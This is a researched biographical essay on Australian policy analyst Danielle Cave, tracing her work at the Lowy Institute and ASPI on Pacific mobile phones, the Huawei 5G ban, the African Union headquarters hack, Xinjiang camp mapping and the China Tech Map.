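# Danielle Cave's career: from the Lowy Institute and government to the leadership of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute

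## Education, the Lowy Institute and government work before 2017

Danielle Cave is an Australian policy researcher who has written on the Pacific Islands, the politics of the internet in Asia and Chinese technology companies. Her latest confirmed post, as of April 2025, was at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. A conference programme from that month, UNSW Canberra's *The Athena Series* (2025), lists her as Director of Executive, Strategy and Research in the timetable and Head of the same area in the biography. She ran the executive director's office, communications and large strategic projects, and oversaw the institute's research output.

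The Australian Government set up ASPI in 2001 and owns all of it. According to ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025), the Minister for Defence appoints the governing council, which includes a nominee of the Leader of the Opposition. The Department of Defence is a major funder, and other Australian agencies, foreign governments and companies also contribute. ASPI's charter nonetheless requires it to work independently of the government and to offer ministers advice on defence and strategy from outside their departments. ASPI had 66 staff in June 2025.

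Cave joined ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre (ICPC) in 2017. The centre's work is now part of ASPI's Cyber, Technology and Security Program. In *Danielle Cave, Senior Analyst, International Cyber Policy Centre, Australian Strategic Policy Institute* (Chia, 2018), Cave said she studied how cyberspace and new technologies affect foreign policy and national security, and described ASPI as "government and industry funded".

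Cave earned a bachelor's degree in business at the University of Technology, Sydney, and a master's in international security at the University of Sydney. She then spent two years as editorial coordinator at the Sydney bureau of the Yomiuri Shimbun, Japan's largest daily newspaper, according to an early biography, Devpolicy's *Danielle Cave*. At the start of 2009 she joined the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney that takes money from private donors, members, companies and governments. She was a research associate in its Myer Foundation Melanesia Program, which covered Papua New Guinea and its neighbours. The Lowy Institute's *Danielle Cave* page lists her interests as Australia's relations with the Pacific, social media in the islands and the new Asian aid donors.

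Cave also worked for two government bodies. In 2011 and 2012 she spent 18 months on secondment to AusAID, then the government's aid agency, in its research, communications and Asia strategy sections. AusAID and the Lowy Institute shared the cost, and she worked for both during that time. The other was the Office of National Assessments, which wrote intelligence assessments for the prime minister. UNSW Canberra lists the agency without giving her role or dates, and her 2012 Lowy biography leaves it out, so it is unclear when she worked there.

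### Phones and politics in the Pacific

In November 2012, after the secondment ended, Cave argued in *Digital Islands* (2012) that cheap mobile phones were changing how Pacific Islanders dealt with their governments and could do still more for the region's development. The region has 22 small countries and territories and just over ten million people, spread over a third of the globe's surface.

The first cause was telecommunications reform. Tonga opened its market in 2003 and most of its neighbours followed, about a decade after many other developing countries. New operators, above all the Irish-owned Digicel, brought prices down. In Fiji, call rates fell by 44 per cent within months of competition starting. In Papua New Guinea, where Digicel arrived in 2007, the price of a SIM card fell by 80 per cent in eight months, and mobile subscriptions rose from 100,000 in 2006 to about 2.4 million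 five years later. People who could not afford a computer, or who lived where there was no fixed connection, went online by phone, and for many of them that meant Facebook. The region's population was also young, with about a fifth aged between 15 and 24.

Cave put the share of Pacific Islanders with access to a mobile phone at about 60 per cent, up from under 10 per cent in 2006. The 60 per cent figure needs some care because it came partly from a telecommunications consultancy's estimate. Papua New Guinea had seven million of the region's ten million people but only 34 subscriptions per 100 inhabitants. Even if everyone in the other countries had a phone, Papua New Guinea's 2.4 million subscribers would bring the regional total to only roughly 54 per cent. The estimate can be right only if many people were using someone else's phone. That is quite possible, since Cave noted that a family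 or a whole community might share one subscription, although some people held several.

Her political evidence is mostly cases, several from Papua New Guinea. In 2011 a Facebook group against domestic violence gained 5,000 members in 48 hours, after reports that police had done nothing about a former officer who beat his wife. The superintendent in charge received more than 500 emails and opened an investigation into whether police had been sheltering the man. In early 2012 bloggers and Facebook users took up an allegation that a child had died because the family could not pay a hospital in advance, and the health minister ordered an inquiry.

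In the largest case, about ten thousand people protested in Port Moresby on 10 April 2012 against a plan to postpone the national elections by six months and a law on the conduct of judges. Organisers had spread the details by text message, Facebook and Twitter. Prime Minister Peter O'Neill came to the stadium and agreed to keep to the general election timetable, and to repeal the law if the chief justice stepped down. Cave wrote that this "seemed to underline the political power of social media". She was right to be cautious, because students marching from the university, civil society groups and trade unions all took part, and nothing in the case separates their influence from that of text messages and social media.

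Papua New Guinea had about 136,000 Facebook users in late 2012, or one person in fifty. The online public that Cave described there, including the busy discussion group Sharp Talk, was young and unusually well connected. It embarrassed officials, but it may not have represented the views of the rest of the population. A collection of successful campaigns also can't show how many others failed.

Cave also included counterexamples. In December 2011, people in Papua New Guinea circulated text messages calling for the forcible eviction of Chinese residents, and police responded by setting up roadblocks near government buildings. Officers complained that phones had made criminals better organised. The government announced a committee to monitor citizens who expressed "subversive" views, though Cave found no sign that it had quietened anyone.

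Fiji gave Cave the best test of whether a government could gain an online audience by spending money. Its military-led government paid an American public relations firm, Qorvis Communications, US$40,000 a month for work that included running blogs and Twitter accounts. Almost 200,000 Fijians were on Facebook, but the prime minister's Twitter account had about 600 followers after 550 tweets, and the official blogs drew few comments. Blogs hosted in Australia and New Zealand, however, had become an influential source of news about Fiji after the government imposed censorship in 2009. Cave concluded that spending could not make up for the lack of free and open debate.

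China appears in the paper mainly as a supplier. Cave wrote that it was filling a gap in the market. A satellite deal promised cheap internet and international calls to seven countries, and a Chinese loan had paid for Vanuatu's government computer network, which the telecommunications company Huawei serviced. She called Huawei "Chinese Government-owned", a label the company rejects, but did not warn that this posed a security risk. Only local bloggers express suspicion in the paper. Some in Fiji had little public information about a data centre built with a US$20 million Chinese loan, so they had found the building on Google Earth. Others in Papua New Guinea wanted to know how their government would repay A$3 billion borrowed from China for a highway.

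Cave's claim about development was about potential, and the evidence for it is thinner. Pilot services existed in Fiji, where 13,000 people subscribed to a scheme that let them text questions to a team of 20 doctors, and in Papua New Guinea, where a health messaging service had attracted almost 30,000 subscribers within months. Cave judged such efforts "tentative and ad hoc". She wanted the Australian aid program to write a strategy for technology in the Pacific, pay for mobile applications such as weather warnings for fishermen, and collect reports from the public on failing roads and clinics. She cited research that linked a ten per cent rise in broadband penetration to between 0.9 and 1.5 per cent of extra annual growth in income per head. That research covered 25 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries whose economies are very different from that of Solomon Islands. She also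 cited a World Bank figure of 0.81 per cent for a ten per cent rise in mobile penetration in low- and middle-income economies, which is more relevant to the Pacific.

The advice went to an agency where Cave had just worked and which had helped pay her salary. The paper's author note describes this connection in full. AusAID had also supported some of the projects she praised. Her own research included a 2011 survey of journalists, bloggers, academics and officials, correspondence with two phone companies, and a year of watching Sharp Talk.

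Later evidence supports the direction of change she saw, though not the speed that "revolution" implies. After the Covid-19 pandemic, the Lowy Institute's *Building the Australia-PNG Digital Ecosystem* still described Pacific internet access and phone use as rising steadily "from a very low base", and social media as playing a greater part in elections.

### Digital Asia, Taiwan and Hong Kong

Cave's next work for the Lowy Institute shifted north to Asia and was much lighter in form. For about two and a half years she compiled columns of annotated links for The Interpreter, the institute's online magazine. The main series, Digital Asia, ran weekly, except on the first Friday of each month, when a column on digital diplomacy took its place. In *Digital diplomacy links*, Cave wrote that Australian diplomats were behind the rest of the world in their use of the internet, and that she wanted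 to show them the most creative and effective work elsewhere. She occasionally gave the slot to open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as photographs that soldiers post online. In *Open source intelligence links*, she described it as a growing part of what both states and private groups collect. A fourth series dealt with influence online.

The instalments in the Lowy Institute archive cover Vietnamese hackers, censorship in Southeast Asia, false news in India, Chinese technology firms in Israel, China's plan to build its own Wikipedia and the use of Twitter across the Taiwan Strait. One column on influence pointed to the growth of disinformation as a business. Another followed the Chinese government's online promotion of One Belt One Road, its programme of infrastructure building abroad. These were reading lists with short comments and don't amount to a thesis,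 but they show her interest in Chinese technology firms and online propaganda while she was writing for Lowy. Her earlier writing there had treated the internet chiefly as a tool for citizens. By the Lowy Institute's count, she wrote 99 articles for The Interpreter.

While writing the columns, Cave began a doctorate in the Department of Political and Social Change at the Australian National University's Coral Bell School of Asia Pacific Affairs. According to a contributor's biography at New Mandala, a website on Southeast Asian affairs, she was living in Taipei and studying the connections between activists in Taiwan and Hong Kong, both online and in person. Her research continued the interest in activism from *Digital Islands*, which had covered bloggers and protest organisers, but shifted from how activists put pressure on one government to how they connected across a border.

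She also held a Google policy fellowship, which *Danielle Cave*, a biography from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, dates to 2016. Her host was Digital Asia Hub, a non-profit research group in Hong Kong that studies the internet and society. Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center helped start it with academic, civil society and business partners, and the center's *Digital Asia Hub* page lists individual, institutional and corporate donations as the hub's funding.

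There is no public sign that Cave finished the doctorate. Lowy biographies written after she became a senior analyst at ASPI still described her as a PhD scholar. The 2025 programme from UNSW Canberra puts "Dr" before the names of several other speakers, including an ASPI colleague, but not before hers, and her biography in it does not mention doctoral study. She is therefore unlikely to have finished, though these sources do not show when or why she stopped.

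### Women in Australian foreign policy

Cave wrote *Foreign territory: Women in international relations* with colleagues from the Lowy Institute. It came out in July 2019, about two years after she had moved to ASPI, but the research took three years, so it would have started around 2016, while she was still at Lowy. The study covered the Australian workforce in diplomacy, trade, defence and intelligence, and the Lowy Institute summary reports "severe gender imbalances" despite some prominent women at the top.

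On the day of release, Cave gave her own account in *Stark gender divide hampers Australian strategic policymaking*, published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist. She wrote that women remained shut out of many of the most influential roles and decision-making bodies. She argued mainly on practical grounds that foreign policy needs analysts and problem-solvers, that mixed workforces produce a broader range of ideas and better decisions, and that Australia was therefore wasting talent. In a separate article for The Interpreter, she called for another independent review of the intelligence agencies because none of the earlier ones had examined why so few women reached senior posts.

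Stephenson and Harris Rimmer (2019), two scholars at Griffith Law School, welcomed the study. They called it the largest ever on gender diversity in Australian international affairs, and concluded from it that the field was behind the rest of the public service, comparable countries and even Australian companies. They also thought the field had long ignored research on gender, so a report from a mainstream foreign policy institute was more useful to them.

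The Strategist's *Women's leadership in international affairs* describes women as close to parity in the leadership of some core ministries, for the first time in Australia's history. It also finds little ethnic diversity among the senior leaders of government agencies, most of whom are still white.

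## Joining ASPI and the argument over Huawei, 2017–2019

Cave moved to ASPI in mid-2017. She was still writing her Lowy Institute column on 2 June (*Digital Asia links*, 2017), and by 14 August the Australian Institute of International Affairs (2017) described her as a senior analyst at the ICPC.

The centre's head was Fergus Hanson, a former diplomat. He had run the Lowy Institute's polling program before a fellowship in early 2012, according to Brookings' *Fergus Hanson*. Cave had joined Lowy in 2009, so the two had probably been colleagues already. Hanson was probably quite new to the post, since the centre's founder, Tobias Feakin, was due to become a government ambassador in January 2017, according to the Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs*.

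Cave continued to write about the Pacific at first. At the end of May 2018, in an article on the website Open Forum, she criticised a plan by Papua New Guinea's communications minister to shut down Facebook there for a month, and a fortnight later she turned to Huawei.

### China's intelligence law and the 5G decision

In 2018 the Australian government had to decide whether to let Huawei, then the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, help build the country's 5G mobile networks. A Labor government had kept the company out of the National Broadband Network in 2012. Huawei had still become Australia's largest supplier of 4G equipment, and Jeremy Mitchell, its director of corporate and public affairs, said that over half of Australians used its equipment in some way for mobile broadband.

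Much of the public argument was about back doors, flaws that someone deliberately leaves in a system to get past its normal controls. Cave thought these were a serious concern but not the main one. *Huawei highlights China's expansion dilemma*, her article in The Strategist on 15 June 2018, began with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 of the law, which ICPC fellow Elsa Kania had already written about on the same site, requires all Chinese organisations and citizens to "support, cooperate with, and collaborate in national intelligence work" and to keep secret whatever they know of that work. The state promises to protect those who help.

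Cave therefore gave little weight to Huawei's intentions, because even an honest, well-run company could have a duty to help Chinese intelligence and not to tell its customers. She called the law "uncompromising evidence" that no Chinese company was suitable for the 5G network or other public infrastructure.

The rest of her article was about how the law would hurt China. China would gather more intelligence by having more organisations collect it, but every Chinese company selling abroad, private or state-owned, would come under suspicion, especially in countries that spend money on countering espionage. Cave did not think the party-state could both use its companies heavily for intelligence and do much to help them succeed overseas. She predicted that Huawei would lose out in Australia. She also told governments and companies to prepare for boycotts like those that had already hit Norwegian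 salmon and South Korean supermarkets.

The secrecy duty is the strongest part of this case. In January 2019, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the company had never received a government request for improper information (Detrick, 2019, *Huawei Doesn't Spy for the Chinese, Says Founder Ren Zhengfei*). A company that had received such a request would have to say the same, so outsiders can learn very little from the denial. This is also hard on Huawei, which could be telling the truth and have no way to show it.

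But the law alone isn't enough to support Cave's conclusion, because it applies equally to Chinese companies she wasn't proposing to ban, such as toy manufacturers. Her conclusion also depends on the claim that 5G is critical infrastructure because much of the economy would come to rely on it.

### The African Union headquarters

Cave made her best-known contribution to the debate on 13 July 2018. A week earlier Greg Austin, a cyber security scholar who has been a professor at UNSW Canberra, had written in The Strategist that supporters of a ban had not looked at all the available information. Cave agreed with him on this point, though not with his wider argument, and supplied information that nobody had been discussing.

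It concerned the US$200 million headquarters of the African Union (AU) in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for, built and furnished, and which opened in January 2012. In *A Addis-Abeba, le siège de l'Union africaine espionné par Pékin* (2018), Tilouine and Kadiri of Le Monde reported that the AU's small computing team had noticed in January 2017 that its servers were busiest between midnight and 2 am, when the offices were empty. A technician investigated and found that the AU's internal data was going to servers in Shanghai. The journalists' sources believed that this had happened every night for five years. The AU then bought its own servers, turned down China's offer to configure them and began encrypting its communications. In July 2017 Algerian and Ethiopian specialists found microphones under desks and in the walls.

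Le Monde blamed Chinese engineers for leaving two back doors in the system, but did not name their employer. Cave went through Huawei's promotional material and AU tender documents, and in *The African Union headquarters hack and Australia's 5G network* (2018) she identified Huawei as the main technology supplier in the building. The AU had signed a contract with Huawei on 4 January 2012. Huawei replaced ordinary office computers with simple terminals and moved the programs and files to central servers, a design it advertised as safer against hackers and leaks. The company said it had "deployed all computing and storage resources" in the AU's central data centre. It also installed the Wi-Fi and trained the AU's technicians.

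Cave did not accuse Huawei of taking part. She considered other possibilities, including an insider, incompetence, and a theft that Huawei never noticed, and noted that ZTE, another Chinese company, had also supplied some equipment. She argued that the episode reflected badly on Huawei even if it was innocent, because it had sold the AU a system for protecting confidential data, and the data had apparently leaked on about 1,825 nights in a row. She called a supplier that could miss that "a national security concern".

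China's ambassador to the AU called the story "absurd", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). Moussa Faki, the head of the AU Commission, called the allegations "totally false" and said that the AU had no secret defence files worth stealing, Africanews (2018) reported. He was speaking in Beijing beside China's foreign minister. Mitchell told the Australian Financial Review that Cave's article was a witch-hunt without facts. Independent.lk reprinted the Review's report as *Huawei linked to major data breach*.

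Huawei later gave a more detailed answer, saying that the AU's own staff had run the system, that Huawei had no access to the data, and that the AU's core business data was never on the equipment. Parts of this are hard to reconcile with other accounts. In the same statement, Huawei said it had supplied servers and storage equipment, but a spokesperson told the BBC that its data centre facilities there had no storage or data transfer functions. A senior AU official also told Le Monde that, after the discovery, the AU had quietly dismissed the Chinese engineers managing its systems at the headquarters. The official did not say whom they worked for.

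There is fairly good evidence that a theft took place. Several people inside the AU described it to Le Monde, and officials confirmed it to the Financial Times, as Aglionby, Feng and Yang reported in *African Union accuses China of hacking its HQ*. But the sources were all anonymous, and no technical report has been published that would let others check their claims. The firewall tenders Cave cited are consistent with a theft, but any large organisation buys firewalls.

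The evidence against Huawei itself is much weaker. New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019), which credits Cave with finding the Huawei connection, concluded that the case did not prove that Huawei's systems had back doors or that the company was complicit in spying. How the data got out is still unknown. Charles Clancy, a former researcher at the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Congress that the Chinese military could have planted its tools without the supplier's knowledge or help. Poorly written software would also have been enough to expose the data.

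Cave's claim that Huawei could hardly have missed the theft assumes that its staff were monitoring the network after installation, which Huawei denied. Her fallback argument, that a supplier that didn't notice the theft is also a risk, has the same weakness. If the AU's technicians were in charge of the network, they were at least partly responsible for the failure.

Despite the spying allegations, the AU signed a new agreement with Huawei in 2019 covering broadband, cloud computing, 5G and artificial intelligence, according to *African Union Renews Huawei Alliance After Allegations of Spying*. Price may have mattered as much as trust, since China has subsidised such technology across Africa.

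### Objections from Austin, Huawei and Hawes

Austin's own article, *The campaign against Huawei* (2018), is a good challenge to Cave because it does not defend the company. He was willing to assume that Huawei's products contained back doors, by design or by mistake. He argued that a sensible government should assume the same about all its equipment, wherever it comes from, and build systems that stay secure anyway. Flaws in Microsoft Windows had done far more documented damage in Australia than anything from Huawei, some of it through hacking tools made by the NSA, and the Australian Defence Department still used Windows.

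He also doubted that a ban would protect many secrets, because Chinese and American agencies could already read most of Australia's unencrypted traffic, much of which passes through other countries. He roughly guessed that 95 per cent of Australians relied on some Chinese-made system for their communications. He thought the intelligence law mattered less than people supposed, since American companies had given the NSA access to their data without being legally required to.

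Austin's article has two weaknesses. He accepted that states such as China and the United States can more easily plant back doors in products from companies on their own territory, which is a reason to care where equipment comes from. He also wrote almost entirely about espionage. Although a hostile state can already read Australian emails, access to a 5G network might also let it switch parts of the network off.

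Hawes (2022), a legal scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, made a fuller case against the evidence in *Huawei*, arguing that the company really is private. Its employees own about 99 per cent of it through a union fund and elect 115 representatives, who choose the board. Communist Party branches in private companies mostly serve the owners, who often run the branches themselves. Public investigations had found no case of Huawei helping China to spy. Britain had gone furthest, with a centre for testing the company's equipment. The centre found many defects, but British officials did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

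Much of this does not answer Cave's argument. Article 7 covers private companies too, so it makes little difference who owns Huawei. The studies of party branches deal with private companies in general, and Hawes noted that Huawei's branch is unusually active, though as a training centre for staff and not as a political body. The claim that Chinese companies regularly resist party orders that would hurt their business is more relevant. Hawes pointed to corruption and infighting within the security services, and to officials whom companies had "captured". This is a fair warning against assuming that every party-state order takes effect. But refusing an intelligence agency is much riskier than ignoring an environmental campaign, and Hawes gave no example of a company that had refused one.

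Hawes nonetheless accepted that keeping Huawei out of 5G might be prudent, and did not want Australia to let it in. Cave never claimed to have proof that Huawei had spied. They disagreed about what a government needs before it excludes a supplier. Cave thought it was enough that a foreign state could direct the company in secret and that nobody outside could check. Hawes thought a merely "potential" threat was a poor basis for sanctions, and that the ban would give Australians a false sense of security while their governments kept encryption weak to help their own police and spies.

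On this point Cave has the better argument, at least for a network that a country will depend on for many years. Waiting for proof would mean acting only after the damage was done. Testing helps somewhat, but it covers the equipment as it is on the day, and the manufacturer keeps sending software updates long afterwards. Hawes is right, however, that banning one supplier does nothing to stop attacks that don't depend on Huawei.

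### The ban and Cave's defence of it

On 23 August 2018 the government barred "high-risk vendors" from 5G, meaning suppliers that a foreign state could probably direct. It did not publicly name Huawei or ZTE, but Huawei said the government had told it that both were banned. Huawei called the decision politically motivated and warned of higher costs (Tomás, 2018, *Huawei says Australian 5G ban is politically motivated*). Vodafone Australia also opposed the ban (RCR Wireless, *Australia bans Huawei, ZTE from providing 5G gear to local carriers*), and China's foreign ministry complained of "ideological prejudice".

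In October, Mike Burgess, the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic spy agency, made the technical reasoning public. He said operators used to keep risky suppliers at the edge of a network, away from the core that handles its sensitive functions, but that this distinction "collapses" in 5G, so a threat anywhere in the network threatens all of it. Mcguirk (2018), in *Spy chief wanted ban on China telecoms from Australian 5G*, reported that Burgess was concerned about power, water and hospitals as well as secrets. Mitchell called the claim about the edge a myth and insisted that operators could secure the edge.

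Cave probably had little to do with the decision. Malcolm Turnbull, then prime minister, had spent months on the question from late 2017 and had pressed Burgess for a way to manage the risk without a ban, according to *Red Zone*, a book on Australia and China. The Financial Review had reported before the ban that the security agencies wanted Huawei out. Cave and her colleagues did affect the public debate, and ASPI later collected its articles on the subject in one volume. In the Lowy Institute's *2019 Report*, which asked about choosing technology suppliers without mentioning Huawei, 44 per cent of Australians put protection from foreign state intrusion first, ahead of two other priorities at 28 per cent each.

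In September 2019 Cave, now deputy head of the ICPC, defended the ban in *Australia and the great Huawei debate*. Her case had grown well beyond the intelligence law and now rested on risks, transparency and trust. She cited Huawei's work for the police in Xinjiang and allegations of intellectual property theft among the risks. She also wrote that governments had to protect the accuracy and availability of data on the network as well as its secrecy, which answers Austin's narrow focus on spying.

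As an example of Huawei's lack of transparency, Cave cited an executive's claim that the company had a single party branch, which met outside working hours under a retired employee. Chinese-language sources indicated that by 2007 it had more than 300 branches and 12,000 party members. Hawes may be right that the branches do nothing sinister, but a company that wants foreign governments to trust it should get the number right. Cave also wanted to know why Huawei had not ordered an independent review of the African Union affair. Ren had said only that the breach had nothing to do with Huawei.

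Cave rejected the British testing centre as a model because it could deal only with technical risks, its reports on Huawei had been getting worse, and it gave the most troublesome supplier an advantage over its competitors through tailored advice on improving its products. She concluded that, on the evidence, the ban was "the only possible decision". That is too strong, because Britain had found another way to handle the company, even if it was working badly, and Burgess had devised some protective measures before the government judged that no combination of them was enough. Her milder claim that the decision was right is easier to defend.

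She also denied that Washington had pushed Australia into it, and noted that Turnbull took credit for urging President Trump to take 5G more seriously. The Financial Review had written of American pressure, though both accounts could be true.

### Silence about Chinese cyberattacks

Cave praised the government's 5G decision but criticised how it talked about China. In *The great wall of silence* (November 2018), she complained that ministers had publicly blamed Russia, Iran and North Korea for cyberattacks over the previous year, but not China. They had even accused Russian military intelligence of breaking into the email accounts of a small British television station. Australians were learning from the media that hackers in China had "utterly compromised" the Australian National University's network, and that China's Ministry of State Security had directed a surge of attacks on Australian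 companies. In 2017 the two countries had agreed not to steal commercial secrets online.

Cave disputed the usual defence of silence, that it protects a valuable relationship and that private complaints work better. She said there was no proof that private complaints had ever changed China's behaviour for long, and that Beijing had mostly carried on as usual after tough decisions. She thought the habit of silence had also led officials to censor themselves and left little room for new ideas. She wanted a "country agnostic" policy that would name any state responsible for an attack, and she suggested criminal charges against individual hackers, as in the United States.

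She had no proof that publicly blaming China for cyberattacks would change its behaviour either, and she admitted that the approach was unlikely to deter North Korea. Her better argument holds even if blaming attackers doesn't deter them. Companies and universities need to know who is attacking them, and a government that keeps quiet is badly placed to ask them to disclose their own breaches.

Cave returned to the question in February 2019, after hackers attacked Parliament House and the main political parties. The New Daily's *China opened doors to hackers* (2021) reported that Australia joined its allies in July 2021 in accusing China of exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system. By November 2025 Burgess, by then the head of ASIO, the domestic security agency, was saying publicly that Chinese hackers had been probing Australia's critical infrastructure. Beijing lodged a protest,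 according to the University of Queensland (2025). Cave thought Australian governments had been keeping quiet to avoid such objections.

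## Research on Xinjiang and on Chinese technology companies abroad, 2018–2021

In November 2018, the ICPC published a study of 28 "re-education" camps in Xinjiang. The authorities in this north-western region of China were detaining Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities on a very large scale. Cave introduced the study in The Strategist with two ICPC colleagues, the analyst Fergus Ryan and the researcher Nathan Ruser (Australia-China Relations Institute, 2018). As a student, Ruser had used data from the fitness app Strava to find military bases.

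### Measuring the camps

In *Mapping China's 're-education' camps*, Cave, Ryan and Ruser (2018) built on earlier research. They credited the researcher Adrian Zenz, who had collected construction tenders, and Shawn Zhang, whose work went into their database. They also used reports from Human Rights Watch, the Bitter Winter blog and several news organisations. They matched the documents to places on satellite images, measured the buildings, and compared images from 2016 to 2018 to see how each site had grown. Censors were already taking tenders and government pages offline, so the team saved copies of its Chinese documents in the Internet Archive.

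The researchers' test was whether they could prove that the sites were not prisons, drug rehabilitation centres or genuine vocational schools. A satellite image can't prove this by itself, so the documents and witness reports mattered as much as the measurements.

By late September 2018 the 28 camps had 2.7 million square metres of floor space, 43 times the size of the Melbourne Cricket Ground. This was 465 per cent more than in early 2016, which implies that the same sites then had a little under 500,000 square metres. The largest camp alone had 526,500 square metres in 2018, more than all 28 had two and a half years earlier.

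These figures cover only 28 camps, which ASPI's *Mapping Xinjiang's 'Re-Education' Camps* called a small sample. Estimates of the total then ranged from about 180 to 1,200. The sample was not random. Many of the camps were included because a journalist or researcher had already noticed them, and fast-growing camps are easier to notice, so average growth across the region may well have been slower. Floor space is also a poor guide to how many people a camp holds.

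The Australian Broadcasting Corporation published some of the research on an interactive site the same day, along with its own reporting. Cave told Chia that the project showed how online tools could give a fuller picture of places largely closed to diplomats, journalists and aid workers. Cave, who had recommended open-source intelligence to readers of her Lowy columns a few years earlier, was now helping to produce it.

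Beijing does not appear to have answered the 2018 study directly. Days before it came out, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying had said that the sites were for vocational training and preventing terrorism, according to *Vocational programs in Xinjiang help fight extremism, terrorism* (2018), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

Australia spoke more openly about Xinjiang than about cyberattacks. That November it told the United Nations Human Rights Council of its "alarm" at reports of mass detention and called for the detainees' release. Collinson (2018) described this as Australia's strongest statement on the subject up to then. Prime Minister Scott Morrison nonetheless said he would not take "a livestream approach" to human rights and preferred to raise such matters directly.

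### Beijing's attack on the later map

The direct attacks came after ASPI published a much larger map in September 2020, showing more than 380 suspected detention sites that the authorities had built or expanded since 2017. Hong Kong Free Press' *China running 380 detention centres in Xinjiang* (2020) reported that the foreign ministry called ASPI "the vanguard of anti-China forces". In October another ministry spokesman said that supposed camps on ASPI's satellite images were office buildings and colleges, according to Global Times' *Anti-China Australian think tank's malicious lies cannot escape justice* (2020). Officials in Xinjiang later disputed four sites, which they said included schools, a logistics park and a home for the elderly. Lew wrote in *Australian researcher hits back at Chinese tabloid over Xinjiang report* that Ruser called these rebuttals "straight-up lies".

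Xu Guixiang, a spokesman for the Xinjiang government, made the broadest claim at a press conference in Beijing on 9 April 2021. He said that 343 of the 380 sites were ordinary schools, offices, hospitals, homes and shops (CGTN, *Officials*, 2021). The American government broadcaster Voice of America judged this false in *China Falsely Attacks Aussie Think Tank Documenting Uyghur Persecution*, and quoted Cave's reply. She said that ASPI checked its work whenever it received "credible feedback", and that the Chinese government had a poor record of presenting facts on the subject.

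More usefully, she listed the corrections. ASPI had added 11 sites and removed six, bringing the total to 385. Four of the six were duplicates, and ASPI no longer believed the other two were operating as detention centres. The low error rate is reassuring, though ASPI was checking its own work.

Xu could have been right about what some of the buildings officially were and still wrong about their use. ASPI had recorded, for example, a school in the city of Kashgar that the authorities turned into a large re-education camp in 2017. But ASPI also accepted that its lower-security sites could look like schools or hospitals. It told them apart by features such as barbed wire around individual buildings, wire tunnels that restricted movement, and a lack of cars. Any further mistakes in the map are most likely to be among these sites. Compounds with high walls and watchtowers are much harder to explain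 as shops. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch had pointed out in 2018 that Beijing could clear its name by letting independent investigators see the sites.

### Deputy director

Cave was the ICPC's deputy director by the time of that exchange. She was still a senior analyst when Chia interviewed her in 2018. The Strategist called her "deputy head" on 11 September 2019, and the ICPC's November 2019 report on technology companies lists her as Deputy Director. The two titles almost certainly refer to the same job, so she was promoted in 2019, probably by early September.

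Cave was already supervising some research before she became deputy. In an interview, she said a government official on secondment to "my team" had written a paper on protecting the digital records that make up Australia's national identity. As deputy, she kept writing reports and also answered publicly for her colleagues' research, as she did with the Xinjiang map.

In the same interview she said that governments and the public had to think about "the proliferation of Artificial Intelligence tools and surveillance technologies around the world", which companies they worked with on critical infrastructure, and where to draw the line on privacy. These questions would take up much of her next three years. She expected censorship, information control and surveillance to grow over the following ten years, and thought that people who did not want this would have to be more vocal. She was more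 hopeful about machine learning, which she thought could help governments make better-informed policy.

### Building the China Tech Map

The ICPC's project Mapping China's Technology Giants began in April 2019. Its public database, the China Tech Map, recorded where Chinese technology companies were working abroad. Cave, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) introduced the database in *Mapping China's technology giants* with 12 companies chosen from the largest and most influential in several industries. They included Huawei, the surveillance camera maker Hikvision, the internet companies Baidu and Tencent, and the telecom operators China Telecom and China Mobile.

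The database grew quickly:

| Version | Companies and organisations | Overseas entries | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 12 | over 1,700 | over 17,000 |
| November 2019 | 23 | over 2,500 | over 26,000 |
| June 2021 | 27 | over 3,800 | over 38,000 |

The first set of counts comes from *This Online Tool Lets You See How Chinese Tech Companies Are Influencing*, an article in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet. The second comes from the legal publisher JD Supra, and the third from ASPI itself, in The Strategist's *Mapping China's Tech Giants* (2021).

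Each entry recorded a "point of overseas presence", which could be almost any lasting connection between a company and another country. In November 2019 the entries included 447 partnerships with universities and research bodies, 145 research laboratories, 88 relationships on 5G in 45 countries, and 63 undersea cables. Each entry could hold up to 15 kinds of information, and the totals imply an average of about ten. The analysts used public material, some of it in Chinese, such as announcements on local government websites.

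This makes the map useful for looking up what a company is doing in a particular country, but a poor measure of Chinese influence. A cable that carries much of a country's internet traffic counts as one entry, and so does a small research partnership. The totals also rose because ASPI added companies and new kinds of entry. In 2021 it began recording donations made during the Covid-19 pandemic, and these 130 entries account for about a tenth of the growth since November 2019. The rise from 1,700 to 3,800 entries therefore does not show that China's technological presence doubled in two years.

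A database drawn from public sources will also miss deals that nobody announced, however thorough the search, and will over-represent companies that advertise heavily. It can more easily record that a city signed a contract for cameras than whether the cameras work.

Even so, others used the data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, combined it with investment records to study Chinese companies' links to artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia. The World Economic Forum turned the first version into an animated map in *Tracing the global rise of China's tech giants*, but drew a rather different lesson than ASPI did. It warned that these companies were now so widespread that governments trying to hold them back could do unexpected damage, for instance to small American wireless companies that relied on Huawei equipment.

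### The argument about the party-state

Cave wrote the April 2019 report with Samantha Hoffman, Alex Joske, Fergus Ryan and Elise Thomas. Their main claim was that the overseas growth of these companies was about more than commerce, because the companies were so closely tied to the Chinese Communist Party. American companies also operate around the world and collect a great deal of data, but the report's authors thought the Chinese companies were different because they had developed within a party-state that "shapes, limits and drives" what they do abroad.

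Hoffman and Joske had each been working on part of this problem. In a separate ASPI report later in 2019, which LINE Today covered, Hoffman examined GTCOM, a Beijing translation company with a state-owned parent and partners overseas. She argued that data collected by such businesses could help the party shape opinion abroad and support Chinese military intelligence. Joske studied Chinese universities with links to the military, to help foreign universities avoid harmful collaborations. Hoffman's work widens Cave's earlier argument about Huawei, because the party may not need to order anyone to spy if it can benefit from data that a company gathers in the ordinary course of business.

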